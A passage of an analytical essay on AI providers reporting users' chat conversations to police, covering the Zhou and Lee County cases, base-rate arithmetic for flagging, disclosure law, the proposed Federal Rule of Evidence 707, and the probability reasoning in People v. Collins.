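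Detectives also had evidence from outside ChatGPT. Zhou's former girlfriend had kept anonymous harassing messages sent to her, and detectives found that details in them matched him, according to *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026). This helped to show that he had not only been venting to a machine, but it did not confirm everything he had typed. His lawyer said that Zhou owned no guns. If so, his claim to own them, which made the danger look much greater, was false.

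On August 13 Zhou pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill or injure, and unlawful use of a communication device. The judge withheld adjudication, which left Zhou without a formal conviction, and sentenced him to eight years of probation, two of them with a GPS ankle monitor. Berrien reports that the judge accepted the plea agreement only because the victim had approved it. Because Zhou pleaded guilty, no court had to decide whether a jury could see the chats or whether the missing replies made them misleading.

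Those replies can change what a message means. "I'm going to kill her tonight" is alarming on its own, but less so if ChatGPT had just asked for the next line of a thriller. Nothing suggests that Zhou was writing fiction, but the issue of missing replies has already come up in a Brazilian case. Police arrested a farmer whom they accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had reported him to the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI supplied only his queries, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026).

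### A threat written to Claude

Anthropic reported the second Florida case. On September 26, 2026, a 30-year-old woman allegedly told Claude she was going to "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she allegedly wrote that she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes both messages from the arrest report.

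The report also describes how her messages reached the police. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, investigators wrote that Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content, and that her statements went to human reviewers because of their severity. The police therefore knew that an automated check had flagged the messages and that a person had then taken them seriously. As in Zhou's case, the published accounts mention no score, and the accusation rests on what the woman typed.

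Zhou had also harassed his victim directly, so his chats supported a case about what he did outside them. For the woman in Lee County, the messages to Claude are themselves the alleged crime. Prosecutors charged her under a Florida statute on written threats, which carries up to 15 years in prison. The statute applies to threats sent in a way that lets another person see them. She told the police she uses AI like a "diary", which suggests she expected no one to read her messages.

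Prosecutors could reply that Anthropic's staff can review chats and did review hers. But in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that people can be convicted for making threats only if they at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see their words as threatening violence. People who believe that only a program will read their words may not have disregarded that risk. A provider's warning that staff may read chats could therefore make it easier to convict users who notice it. A court set her arraignment for November 2.

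### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026, that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, or about two a day. Based on the 800 million weekly users it had reported a year earlier, that is roughly one referral for every four million users.

The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to news reports of two cases, including the Brazilian one. As Rijo points out, it did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It also did not say how many conversations its systems had flagged or how many of those its reviewers had dismissed. Without these figures, outsiders cannot estimate how often the company is wrong.

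OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including any of these numbers. Its existing transparency reports instead count requests from governments. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests for January to June 2026. For the previous six months, OpenAI reported ten and disclosed data in response to one. If those proportions are typical, the police now learn about dangerous users much more often from OpenAI's own referrals than from emergency requests.

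Even complete figures on arrests would not show how accurate the referrals are. An arrest may prevent the violence that would have proved the prediction right. Zhou admitted making threats, but nobody can know whether he would have killed anyone. If police visit a man and find nothing, he may have been harmless, or he may have changed his mind because they came.

### Counting the wrong flags

An invented example shows why errors are hard to avoid. Suppose that 1,000 of a service's 100 million users are planning violence, and an automated check catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. The check would flag 900 people who are planning violence and about 10,000 who are not, so only about 8 percent of its flags would be right.

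The check is 9,000 times as likely to flag someone who is planning violence as someone who is not, a figure called the likelihood ratio. But the service has almost 100,000 other users for each person planning violence, so wrong flags outnumber right ones by 11 to 1. The base rate, which is the share of all users who are planning violence, affects the proportion of wrong flags as much as the quality of the check does.

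Human review can improve these results considerably. Suppose reviewers refer 80 percent of the people the check flagged correctly and 5 percent of those it flagged by mistake.

| | Planning violence | Not planning violence | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the check | 900 | about 10,000 | 8% |
| Referred after review | 720 | about 500 | 59% |

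Most of the referrals are now correct, though the police still receive about 500 reports on people who were not planning any harm. The service has also missed 280 people who were planning harm. The check did not flag 100 of them, and the reviewers dismissed the flags on the other 180.

Reviewers achieve this only if they use information that the check did not. For example, they might see that the violent passage belongs to a novel the user has been drafting for weeks, or that he has asked for the same woman's address four times. If they read only the flagged sentence, a passage that misled the software may mislead them too. A reviewer who first sees a high score may also look for reasons to agree with it. OpenAI says its reviewers consider the wider conversation, which is the right approach, but it has not published how often they overrule the software.

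In the example, whether a user is planning violence is also a fact that reviewers could in principle verify. Real users include people who fantasise about revenge, make plans and abandon them, or have not yet decided. Even if a reviewer reads every word correctly, there may be no right answer to find, because the user does not know it either.

### When a provider may tell the police

American law allows these referrals but does not require them. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally prohibits companies that store people's messages from giving them to the government without a warrant or other legal process. One exception allows disclosure if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires immediate disclosure. A mistaken referral can therefore be lawful if the company made it in good faith. The Act does not require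 the company to tell the user.

AppSo (2026), a Chinese technology publication, observes that the Act sets no specific safety standards, so companies set their own vague boundaries. The Act also may not cover assistants at all, since Congress wrote it with email and remote data storage in mind. If it does not, a provider needs no exception and is limited mainly by its own promises to users.

Those promises can be broader than the statutory exception. Anthropic's policy on government requests allows emergency disclosure to avert imminent physical harm or death. But Constantin reports that its privacy policy also allows the company to disclose information to law enforcement when it believes in good faith that doing so is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or to property.

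In the invoice example, nobody's life is in danger, so the emergency exception would not let a provider report the man because of its 0.9 estimate. The provider might instead argue that he consented to disclosure by accepting a policy that mentions property. That argument would be weak if he had only clicked through the terms, and it would turn an exception for emergencies into a general power to report suspected crime.

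Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, PIPEDA, lets a company disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. The company must then inform the person concerned in writing without delay. A company may also disclose information to the authorities on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a past, present or imminent offence. The law would probably have permitted a referral in June 2025 if the reviewers had found such grounds. O'Leary's letter attributes the decision not to refer to OpenAI's own threshold, not to privacy law.

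Under the GDPR's preamble, a company has a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes or threats to public security to the authorities in individual cases. If a user's messages reveal something about their mental health, the company also needs an exception under Article 9. Neither rule requires the company to report anyone.

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The duty also covers crimes that have not happened but are likely to. A hosting service stores information that its users provide, at their request. This arguably describes an assistant that keeps a user's chat history, though a provider could object that the legislature did not have private conversations with a program in mind.

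If Article 18 applies, it sets a lower threshold than OpenAI's, because it requires only a suspicion of a likely crime and does not mention imminence. It also requires the company to provide "all relevant information available". A provider that sent the user's messages without the assistant's replies would struggle to argue that it had complied, since the replies show what the user was responding to.

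### From permission to duty

American law already requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports between January and June 2026, and about 200 referrals over violence in the following quarter. The law does not require providers to search for the material. If it did, a court might treat a company's search as a government search, which the Constitution limits.

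A similar duty would be much harder to apply to planned violence. Software can compare an image with a list of known illegal images, but no such list exists for threats that people will carry out. A provider facing penalties for missing a real threat would probably report every doubtful case, and the police would receive more reports than they could investigate.

Courts could also create a duty through negligence law. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who finds that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to another person must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty also applies if the therapist fails to recognise the danger but should have under the standards of the profession.

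A 2026 lawsuit asks for something similar from OpenAI over a 2025 shooting that killed two people at Florida State University. The suit claims that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to alert someone when the police may need to investigate a specific plan for imminent harm, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. The accused man has pleaded not guilty. Florida's attorney general says the man asked ChatGPT what type of gun to use, which ammunition it took, and when he would find more people on campus, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026).

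Unlike Zhou's messages, none of these questions contains a statement of intent. A hunter might ask the first two, and a student handing out leaflets might ask the third. The danger becomes apparent only when someone combines them, as the assistant does with folic acid and nausea. A rule that covered only stated threats would miss a user who only asks questions.

Therapists also have advantages that providers lack. They talk to a limited number of patients, know their histories and can ask another question before deciding. Courts can judge therapists against professional standards, which do not yet exist for a provider that checks 100 million people. In the invented example, most of the people the provider flags are harmless. The analogy fits best after a trained reviewer has read the conversation and concluded that the user is dangerous, because the provider then knows something about a particular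 person.

### How long a flag lasts

If the provider decides not to refer a user to the police, it may still keep a record of the suspicion. Anthropic can keep a flagged chat for up to two years and its safety score for up to seven, so the score can remain for five years after the chat is deleted.

A provider has good reasons to keep some record. The Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after OpenAI closed the account, and a provider that deleted everything after 30 days could not connect a new warning sign with an old one. A record of closed accounts also helps a provider recognise a banned user who returns. Neither reason justifies keeping a score five years longer than the text it was based on, because a reviewer who finds only an old score of 0.9 cannot tell whether the user was planning a murder or writing about one.

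In the invented example, suppose the service wrongly flags a different 10,000 people each year. After seven years it holds scores for 70,000 people who were planning nothing, and it no longer has the text for 50,000 of them. If one of these users triggers another flag, the old score may make a reviewer more suspicious, although both flags could have the same innocent cause, such as the user writing crime fiction throughout those years.

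A user in the EU could cite the GDPR's storage limitation principle to ask why the score is still necessary once nobody can check it. Deleting the score with the conversation would be fairer, as would keeping it with a short note on why a reviewer dismissed the flag.

### Where to set the threshold

The Tumbler Ridge attack is the obvious argument for reporting more users. A police visit to a harmless person is unpleasant, but a missed attack can kill many people. The police can also check things a provider cannot see, such as gun licences, earlier complaints and whether an intended victim is already afraid. A referral need not lead to an arrest. If officers treat it as a reason to make inquiries, it can be useful even when it is probably wrong.

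Suppose that lowering the threshold in the example lets the check catch 95 percent of the people planning violence but makes it wrongly flag 1 in 1,000 of the others. It would then flag 950 people correctly and about 100,000 by mistake. If reviewers do as well as before, they would refer 40 more people who are planning violence and 4,500 more who are not, which is more than 100 wrong referrals for each additional correct one. Some people would accept that to prevent a massacre, but in practice the reviewers would also have nine times as many conversations to read and would probably make more mistakes.

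A wrong referral can also cause worse harm than an unpleasant visit. Armed officers who expect a killer may misread a frightened person's movements. The Brazilian farmer lost 54 days of freedom before a court had decided whether he was guilty. An innocent user may never learn which message prompted the referral. OpenAI lets users appeal an account closure, but an appeal does not withdraw a report that the police already have.

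Monitoring may also silence people who need help. AppSo warns that users who fear being reported to the police may censor themselves, which would hide some of the people who pose a risk. Someone frightened by his own violent thoughts might confide only in an assistant, which could persuade him to see a doctor or give his gun to a friend. If he expects to be reported, he may say nothing, or he could move to a model that runs on his own computer, where no provider sees the conversation.

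The size of this effect is uncertain, but it would weaken the check as well as harm users. If 300 of the 1,000 people planning violence stopped mentioning it, the original check would catch 630 of the 1,000 instead of 900 and would still flag about 10,000 other people. The share of flags that were correct would fall from 8 to 6 percent. Those who stopped would probably include the most careful planners, whom the police would most want to find.

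A single reporting threshold is therefore a poor choice. When a user names a victim and describes how he will kill her, as Zhou did, a provider has good reason to report him even if it doubts that he will act, because the police can warn her and check his story. When the provider only infers the danger from scattered questions, it should need more evidence before it involves the police. It can first have a trained person read the whole conversation, refuse to help with weapons, or have the assistant ask the user what is going on. If it reports the user, it should send both sides of the relevant conversation and clearly distinguish the user's statements from its own conclusions.

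## The proposed US rule on machine-generated evidence

In the Florida cases, the accusations rested on what the users had typed. Suppose a federal prosecutor charges the man in the invoice example with fraud and wants the jury to hear the assistant's conclusion as well as his questions. She has the conversation and the 0.9 from the provider's files. Her witness is an employee who can find and print the record but does not know how the system calculated the number.

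The Federal Rules of Evidence govern what a jury in a US federal court may hear, and they contain no rule specifically for AI. The 0.9 has to meet the general rules on relevance, authentication and hearsay. It should then have to meet the reliability test for expert opinion, but that test was designed for human witnesses, and the prosecutor is not calling an expert. A proposed Rule 707 would apply the test to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert.

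### Relevance and unfair prejudice

Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. The score of 0.9 is relevant if users with high scores falsify invoices more often than other users.

Rule 403 is a bigger obstacle. It lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. The assistant drew its conclusion from questions that the jury will read for itself, so jurors may count the same evidence twice.

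Suppose that one bookkeeper in 100 falsifies invoices, and that those who do are 891 times as likely as honest ones to ask these questions. The questions then raise the odds of guilt from 1:99 to 9:1, a probability of 0.9, which is the assistant's estimate. If jurors read the questions, reach the same odds, and then treat the assistant's estimate as new evidence of equal strength, they will arrive at odds of about 8,000:1 even though they have learned nothing new.

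A judge could exclude the 0.9 for this reason alone. But Rule 403 favours admission, and a judge who trusts jurors to follow a warning might let them hear the number.

### Authentication under Rule 901(b)(9)

The prosecutor must also show that her exhibits are what she says they are. This standard is low, because she needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree. For the messages, she has to connect the man to the account and show that he, not a colleague at the same computer, typed the questions.

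For the score, she can use Rule 901(b)(9), which covers evidence "describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result". Rule 902(13) lets her replace the live witness with a written certificate. But it is unclear what "accurate" means here. The provider's employee can confirm that the system produced the number 0.9, but not that nine in ten users with this score are falsifying invoices.

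The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the rules, considers authentication much easier to establish than reliability. In a draft note to Rule 707, a proposed rule that is not in force, it says that satisfying Rule 901(b)(9) is not enough to make AI output admissible. The evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried wants to abolish Rule 901(b)(9). *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines his proposal through a study of court opinions.

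The assistant's written reasoning would be harder to authenticate than the score. If the prosecutor has only a summary that a different model wrote, she must show that the summary is faithful to the original.

The man might also claim that somebody fabricated the chat log with AI. The committee has drafted a separate rule on deepfakes, 901(c), which would first require him to present evidence of fabrication. The prosecutor would then have to show that the log is more likely than not authentic. Such disputes are still rare. Only 15 of the 931 federal trial judges who responded to a survey had encountered one. The provider's copies of the chat log would make the man's claim hard to sustain.

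### Why a machine's conclusion is usually not hearsay

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove what the statement asserts. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot question the person who made it. Rule 801 defines a "declarant" as the person who made the statement, so a program's output is usually not hearsay.

In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to a marker on a Google Earth image. The program had placed the marker automatically from a set of coordinates, so no person had made an assertion. The court treated doubts about the marker's accuracy as a matter for authentication. The evidence committee reaches the same result for AI, but its argument is that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

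The result is odd, because being unable to question the source is normally a reason to exclude a statement. If one of the provider's reviewers read the conversation and wrote "user appears to be falsifying invoices", her note would be hearsay, and the prosecutor would need an exception, such as the one for routine business records. If she wrote the note to help the police, the defendant's constitutional right to confront witnesses might also require her to testify. The hearsay rule therefore restricts a person's considered judgement more than the software's inference.

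The man's own messages can be admitted under a different rule. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's own statement is not hearsay when his opponent offers it against him. The prosecutor can also offer the assistant's replies to show what the man was responding to, without asking the jury to believe them.

The user's own adoption of the assistant's conclusion could be the easiest way for it to reach the jury. Suppose the assistant wrote "it sounds as though these invoices are false" and the user answered "yes, so how do I hide them?" He has then adopted the statement as his own, and its reliability as a machine's opinion hardly matters. If the prosecutor offers only the user's messages, Rule 106 lets the user introduce any other part of the conversation that the jury should in fairness consider with them. A defendant in Darren Zhou's position could have used this rule to demand ChatGPT's missing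 replies if the case had gone to trial and anyone still had them.

### The reliability test in Rule 702

Rule 702 governs expert witnesses. The party calling the expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

- (a) the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury;
- (b) the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data;
- (c) it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

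The assistant's conclusion does not clearly meet any of the four requirements. A forensic accountant could help the jury by explaining why someone hiding false invoices would want to know how auditors choose their samples, but a figure of 0.9 alone does not explain this. The system also had data from only a few questions and none of the invoices.

The conclusion is most likely to fail at (c) and (d), because the provider rarely learns whether a user committed fraud and so probably cannot show how often such conclusions are right. It can compare the system's scores with its reviewers' opinions of the same conversations, but that only measures how often the two agree. The prosecutor would need to test the score's calibration on people whose conduct investigators had established independently. Those people would also have to resemble the defendant, since a system tested on convicted fraudsters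 and random members of the public might do badly on bookkeepers, who have ordinary reasons to ask about audits.

The committee's draft note lists other matters a judge should consider, including whether independent evaluators have tested the system and whether the opposing party can access it. It also warns against "function creep", the use of a system for a purpose its makers did not intend. Using a safety score to prove a crime is a clear example, because the score is meant to help a provider decide which conversations to review.

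Other factors in the note are what records the system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce the result. The defence cannot repeat the calculation if the provider has deleted the chat but kept the score, as Anthropic's retention limits allow, or has retired that version of the model.

An explanation of how the system works might help. Feigenson and Carney, in an article excerpted in the committee's papers, argue that an explanation must represent what the system actually did, make sense to the person receiving it, and be detailed enough to justify the output. The assistant's written reasoning is easy to understand, but it may not reflect the computation that produced the 0.9. If an explanation is missing, the committee would let a party make up for it with an expert's account of how the developers trained the system, together with studies showing a low error rate.

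Rule 704(b) could bar even a well-tested score. It forbids an expert witness in a criminal trial to say whether the defendant had the mental state that the crime requires, such as intent in a fraud case. In *Diaz v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed an expert to testify that most drug couriers know what they are carrying, because this was not an opinion about the defendant herself. "Nine in ten users who ask these questions are falsifying invoices" resembles that testimony, but "this man is falsifying invoices" may count as a forbidden opinion about the defendant's intent. The rule refers to an expert witness, so it does not clearly apply if the prosecutor offers the score without one.

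### Court rulings on AI assessments

No court appears to have ruled on whether an assistant's assessment of its user is admissible. The closest decisions concern experts who relied on AI or similar tools to form their opinions. The papers that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) compiled for its May meeting describe two of these decisions.

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over the management of a trust, an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his calculation of damages. He couldn't remember what he had typed or say what sources Copilot had used. The court entered the same prompt into Copilot repeatedly and got a different figure each time. When the court asked whether Copilot's calculations were reliable enough for use in court, Copilot's output said that experts should always verify them. The court found no evidence that Copilot was reliable and rejected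 the expert's figures.

The varying figures are a much better reason for that finding than Copilot's answer, which was itself an untested machine opinion. The prosecutor should therefore run the invoice conversation through the same system many times. If the results range from 0.5 to 0.95, the 0.9 was partly luck. Consistent results would help her, but they wouldn't prove the system is accurate, because it can make the same mistake every time.

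In *Jackson v. Nuvasive* (2025), a federal court in Delaware excluded a damages expert who had relied on software to value patents. He could not explain how one tool calculated each patent's impact score. He understood a second tool better but gave its input factors equal weight without a reason. An accountant who testified that the man was probably guilty because the assistant returned 0.9 would face the same objection.

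A witness who relies on AI can at least be questioned about it in front of the jury. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who used ChatGPT to help write his report, which hurt his side. The prosecutor who offers the 0.9 through a records employee avoids that risk, and Rule 707 is meant to stop her from benefiting from doing so.

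### What Rule 707 would change

Rule 702 would apply to an accountant's testimony that the man was falsifying invoices, and to any AI she had used to form that opinion. It is unclear whether the rule applies if the records employee hands over the same conclusion from a machine. To close this gap, the version of Rule 707 published in August 2025 would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet Rule 702(a) to (d) if Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence from a witness. It would exempt the output of "simple scientific instruments."

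The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026 after reading the public comments.

| | Published in August 2025 | Revised in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated" evidence, undefined | Products of "artificial intelligence", defined |
| What it exempts | Simple scientific instruments | Facts a court may accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |
| Expert to establish reliability | Not expressly required | Ordinarily required |
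| Notice to the other side | Not in the text | Required |

Under the revised rule, the prosecutor would have to notify the defence before trial and would normally need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the 0.9. In "exceptional circumstances", the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

### Objections and replies

The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

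Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, since faxes and emails also come from machines. The published rule applied only to output equivalent to expert testimony, which would have excluded an ordinary email, but lawyers could still have argued about which output met that test. The revised rule uses a definition from a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives set by humans. This plainly includes the 0.9 and arguably a thermostat. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, pointed out that the department uses a different definition and that many technologies familiar in court combine AI with other methods.

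Other critics feared that the rule would encourage the evidence it was meant to control. The pro-business Washington Legal Foundation (2026), for example, argued that the published text would probably lead to more unreliable evidence at trial. A rule that sets conditions for offering AI output without an expert does suggest that parties may try it. The committee responded by making an expert the normal requirement. It considered requiring one in every case, but its reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, expected that testing might eventually make an expert unnecessary for some systems.

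This answer is incomplete, because the expert has to satisfy only the judge. The law professor Andrea Roth, who has advised on the rule, understood the draft to allow an expert's written statement. The jury could then hear the 0.9 with nobody for the defence to question. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents corporations and defence lawyers, raised this problem in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. The committee suggests that judges tell jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. An earlier draft of the warning also told them not to assume it is unreliable for that reason. A warning is a poor substitute for cross-examination, especially when the evidence is a precise number.

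The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Shapiro likewise thought judges could already require an expert under their general power to control how parties present evidence. Roth replied that judges could also admit an AI system's analysis through a lay witness without any reliability test, and called this untenable.

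The last major objection was that the rule is premature. According to the Justice Department, the problem of AI evidence offered without an expert has yet to appear in court. A witness statement in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) quotes a commentary according to which the committee's examples are unlikely to occur, partly because offering such evidence would be risky. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, told the committee that defenders already see the problem. She distinguished a plain copy of a phone's contents from the output of an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns or infers relationships between people. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also said the problem exists now, especially in criminal cases.

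Owens's example is a better argument for the rule than the invoice example. An accusation of fraud with a score of 0.9 is so obviously prejudicial that a careful judge could exclude it under Rule 403. When software labels one of a suspect's contacts as "key", the label looks more like a neutral fact, and a judge may not notice that it is an opinion.

### From publication to the October conference

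The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the rule, with the Justice Department opposed, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Standing Committee, which supervises the committees that draft federal court rules, approved publication that June. The comment period ran from August 15, 2025, to February 16, 2026, and included two public hearings in January.

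On May 7, 2026, the evidence committee decided not to advance the rule. The committee's changes were large enough to require a second round of public comment, but it chose to consult AI experts and practising lawyers first. It sent the revised text to the Standing Committee's meeting of June 3 and 4 for information only. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

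The committee planned to discuss both AI rules at an October 15 conference in Boston. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. It cited concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. The Standing Committee next meets on January 5, 2027.

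Ontario is moving faster than the United States. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the province's Civil Rules Committee expected to produce the text of rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes in November.

### Decisions outside the trial

Rule 707 would not affect many of the decisions where a prosecutor might find the 0.9 most useful. Most of the Rules of Evidence do not apply when a judge issues a search warrant, sets bail or chooses a sentence, or when a grand jury decides whether to indict. A judge could consider the 0.9 together with the man's questions when deciding whether to issue a warrant to search his office.

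Constitutional limits still apply to these decisions but can be loose. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let a sentencing judge consider a program's estimate that a defendant was likely to reoffend, even though the developer would not disclose how the program weighed its factors. The court required warnings about the program's limits and said the estimate could not determine the sentence.

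### Judges who weigh evidence freely

German criminal courts rely much less than US courts on rules of admissibility. Under section 261 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, judges decide according to their free conviction, based on the whole trial. They have no equivalent of Rule 702 that would require them to exclude the assistant's conclusion before considering it. They could hear about the 0.9, appoint an expert to explain how the system works, and give the number no weight.

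German judges must, however, explain a conviction in writing, and an appeal court can overturn it if the reasoning is illogical or incomplete. A judgment would be vulnerable if the judges relied on the 0.9 score without considering how often such scores are wrong. An American jury normally gives no reasons, so nobody can check afterwards how much the score influenced its verdict. It is therefore more important for an American judge to test the score before the jury hears it. A weakness of the German approach is that judges who decide to disregard the score have already seen it.

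## People v. Collins and the limits of proof by probability

If a judge lets the jury hear the assistant's estimate of 0.9, the jury still has to decide whether that is enough to convict. In 1964 a Los Angeles jury heard a far more impressive number and found a married couple guilty of robbery. In *People v. Collins* (1968), the Supreme Court of California overturned the husband's conviction and explained what was wrong with the number.

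### The robbery and the multiplication

On June 18, 1964, Juanita Brooks was walking home through an alley when someone pushed her to the ground and took her purse. She saw a young woman with blond hair running away. John Bass, who was at the end of the alley, saw a white woman with a dark blond ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and mustache.

Police arrested Janet Collins, who wore her blond hair in a ponytail, and Malcolm Collins, who drove a yellow Lincoln. When officers came to the house, Malcolm ran out of the back door and hid in a neighbour's closet. He had paid $35 in traffic fines the day after the robbery, and he and Janet gave different accounts of where the money came from. But Brooks could not identify Janet and had not seen the driver. Bass identified Malcolm at the trial but had been unsure at a police line-up, where Malcolm had no beard.

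To strengthen the identification, the prosecutor called a college mathematics instructor, who explained the product rule. If several events are independent, the probability that they all occur is the product of their separate probabilities. The chance of rolling a two with a die is 1 in 6, for example, so the chance of rolling a two twice in a row is 1 in 36. The prosecutor then proposed a probability for each of six features.

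| Feature | Prosecutor's figure |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1 in 10 |
| Man with a mustache | 1 in 4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Woman with blond hair | 1 in 3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |

Multiplying these probabilities gives 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor called his figures conservative and said the real chance that anyone else shared every similarity was "something like one in a billion". The jury convicted after five ballots.

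### Unproved figures and overlapping features

The court found no evidence for any of the six figures. The instructor had testified that he could not give the probability that a car was yellow, so the prosecutor supplied the numbers himself and invited the jurors to substitute their own. The court doubted that anyone could collect the right data, because nobody knows which cars and people might have been near the alley that morning.

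The prosecutor also had not shown that the features were independent. The court pointed out that most men with beards also have mustaches. If 9 in 10 do, and 1 man in 10 has a beard, then 9 men in 100 have both, while the prosecutor's multiplication gives 1 in 40. Correcting for this overlap alone would change his figure of 1 in 12 million to about 1 in 3.3 million.

A program that scores conversations could make the same mistake. Suppose one honest bookkeeper in 50 asks whether he can change the date on an invoice, one in 50 asks how auditors choose invoices, and one in 50 asks about shared bank accounts. The product rule implies that only 1 in 125,000 asks all three. But a trainee auditor might ask all three, so the true share is probably much higher. A language model can learn that such questions go together, but only if its training data includes enough honest people asking them.

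### A rare description and a guilty couple

Even if 1 in 12 million had been correct, it would only have been the chance that a random couple fitted the description. The prosecutor treated it as the chance that the Collinses were innocent, an error that lawyers now call the prosecutor's fallacy. In a large population, more than one couple may fit even a very rare description. The calculation also depended on the witnesses having described the robbers correctly. The driver might have worn a false beard, and the jury had no formula for working out how likely that was.

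In an appendix, the court calculated the chance of a second matching couple from the prosecutor's own figure, *p* = 1 in 12 million, and the number of couples who could have been in the area, *N*.

1. The chance that no couple fits is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one fits is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *N* is 12 million, this is about 0.632.
2. The chance that exactly one couple fits is *N* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1), or about 0.368.
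3. The chance that more than one fits is the difference, about 0.264.
4. The witnesses had seen one such couple, so the court considered only the cases in which at least one exists. It divided 0.264 by 0.632, which gives about 0.42. The court rounded this to 41 percent.

The prosecutor's evidence therefore left a large chance that another couple matched the description and had committed the robbery. The court compared convicting on that evidence to convicting a man because a witness saw either him or his twin commit the crime.

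However, the 41 percent figure assumes 12 million couples, and the court said only that *N* was more than several million. With six million couples the same formula gives 23 percent, and with two million it gives 8 percent. *A Conversation About Collins* also questions the court's model and concludes that more than one valid model is possible. For instance, if one assumes that the robbers fitted the description, the chance that at least one of 12 million other couples also did is about 63 percent. These doubts do not undermine the court's decision, because the prosecutor had to prove his case and had proved neither *p* nor *N*.

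### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the calculation that the prosecutor needed. It is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the Collinses were at first no more suspect than any of 12 million other couples, so the odds of their guilt were 1 to 12 million. They would certainly fit the description if guilty and would have a 1 in 12 million chance of fitting it if innocent, so the likelihood ratio is 12 million. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives odds of 1 to 1, a probability of 50 percent. The closet and the $35 would raise that probability, but the jury would have had to judge by how much.

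In the invoice example, suppose again that 1 bookkeeper in 100 falsifies invoices, but that those who do are only 50 times, not 891 times, as likely as the others to ask the man's questions. The odds of guilt are 1 to 99 before the questions and 50 to 99 afterwards, so the probability of guilt is 50 in 149, or about 34 percent. Counting people gives the same result. Of 10,000 bookkeepers, 100 falsify invoices and 9,900 are honest. If half of the guilty and 1 percent of the honest ask these questions, then 50 guilty and 99 honest bookkeepers have asked them.

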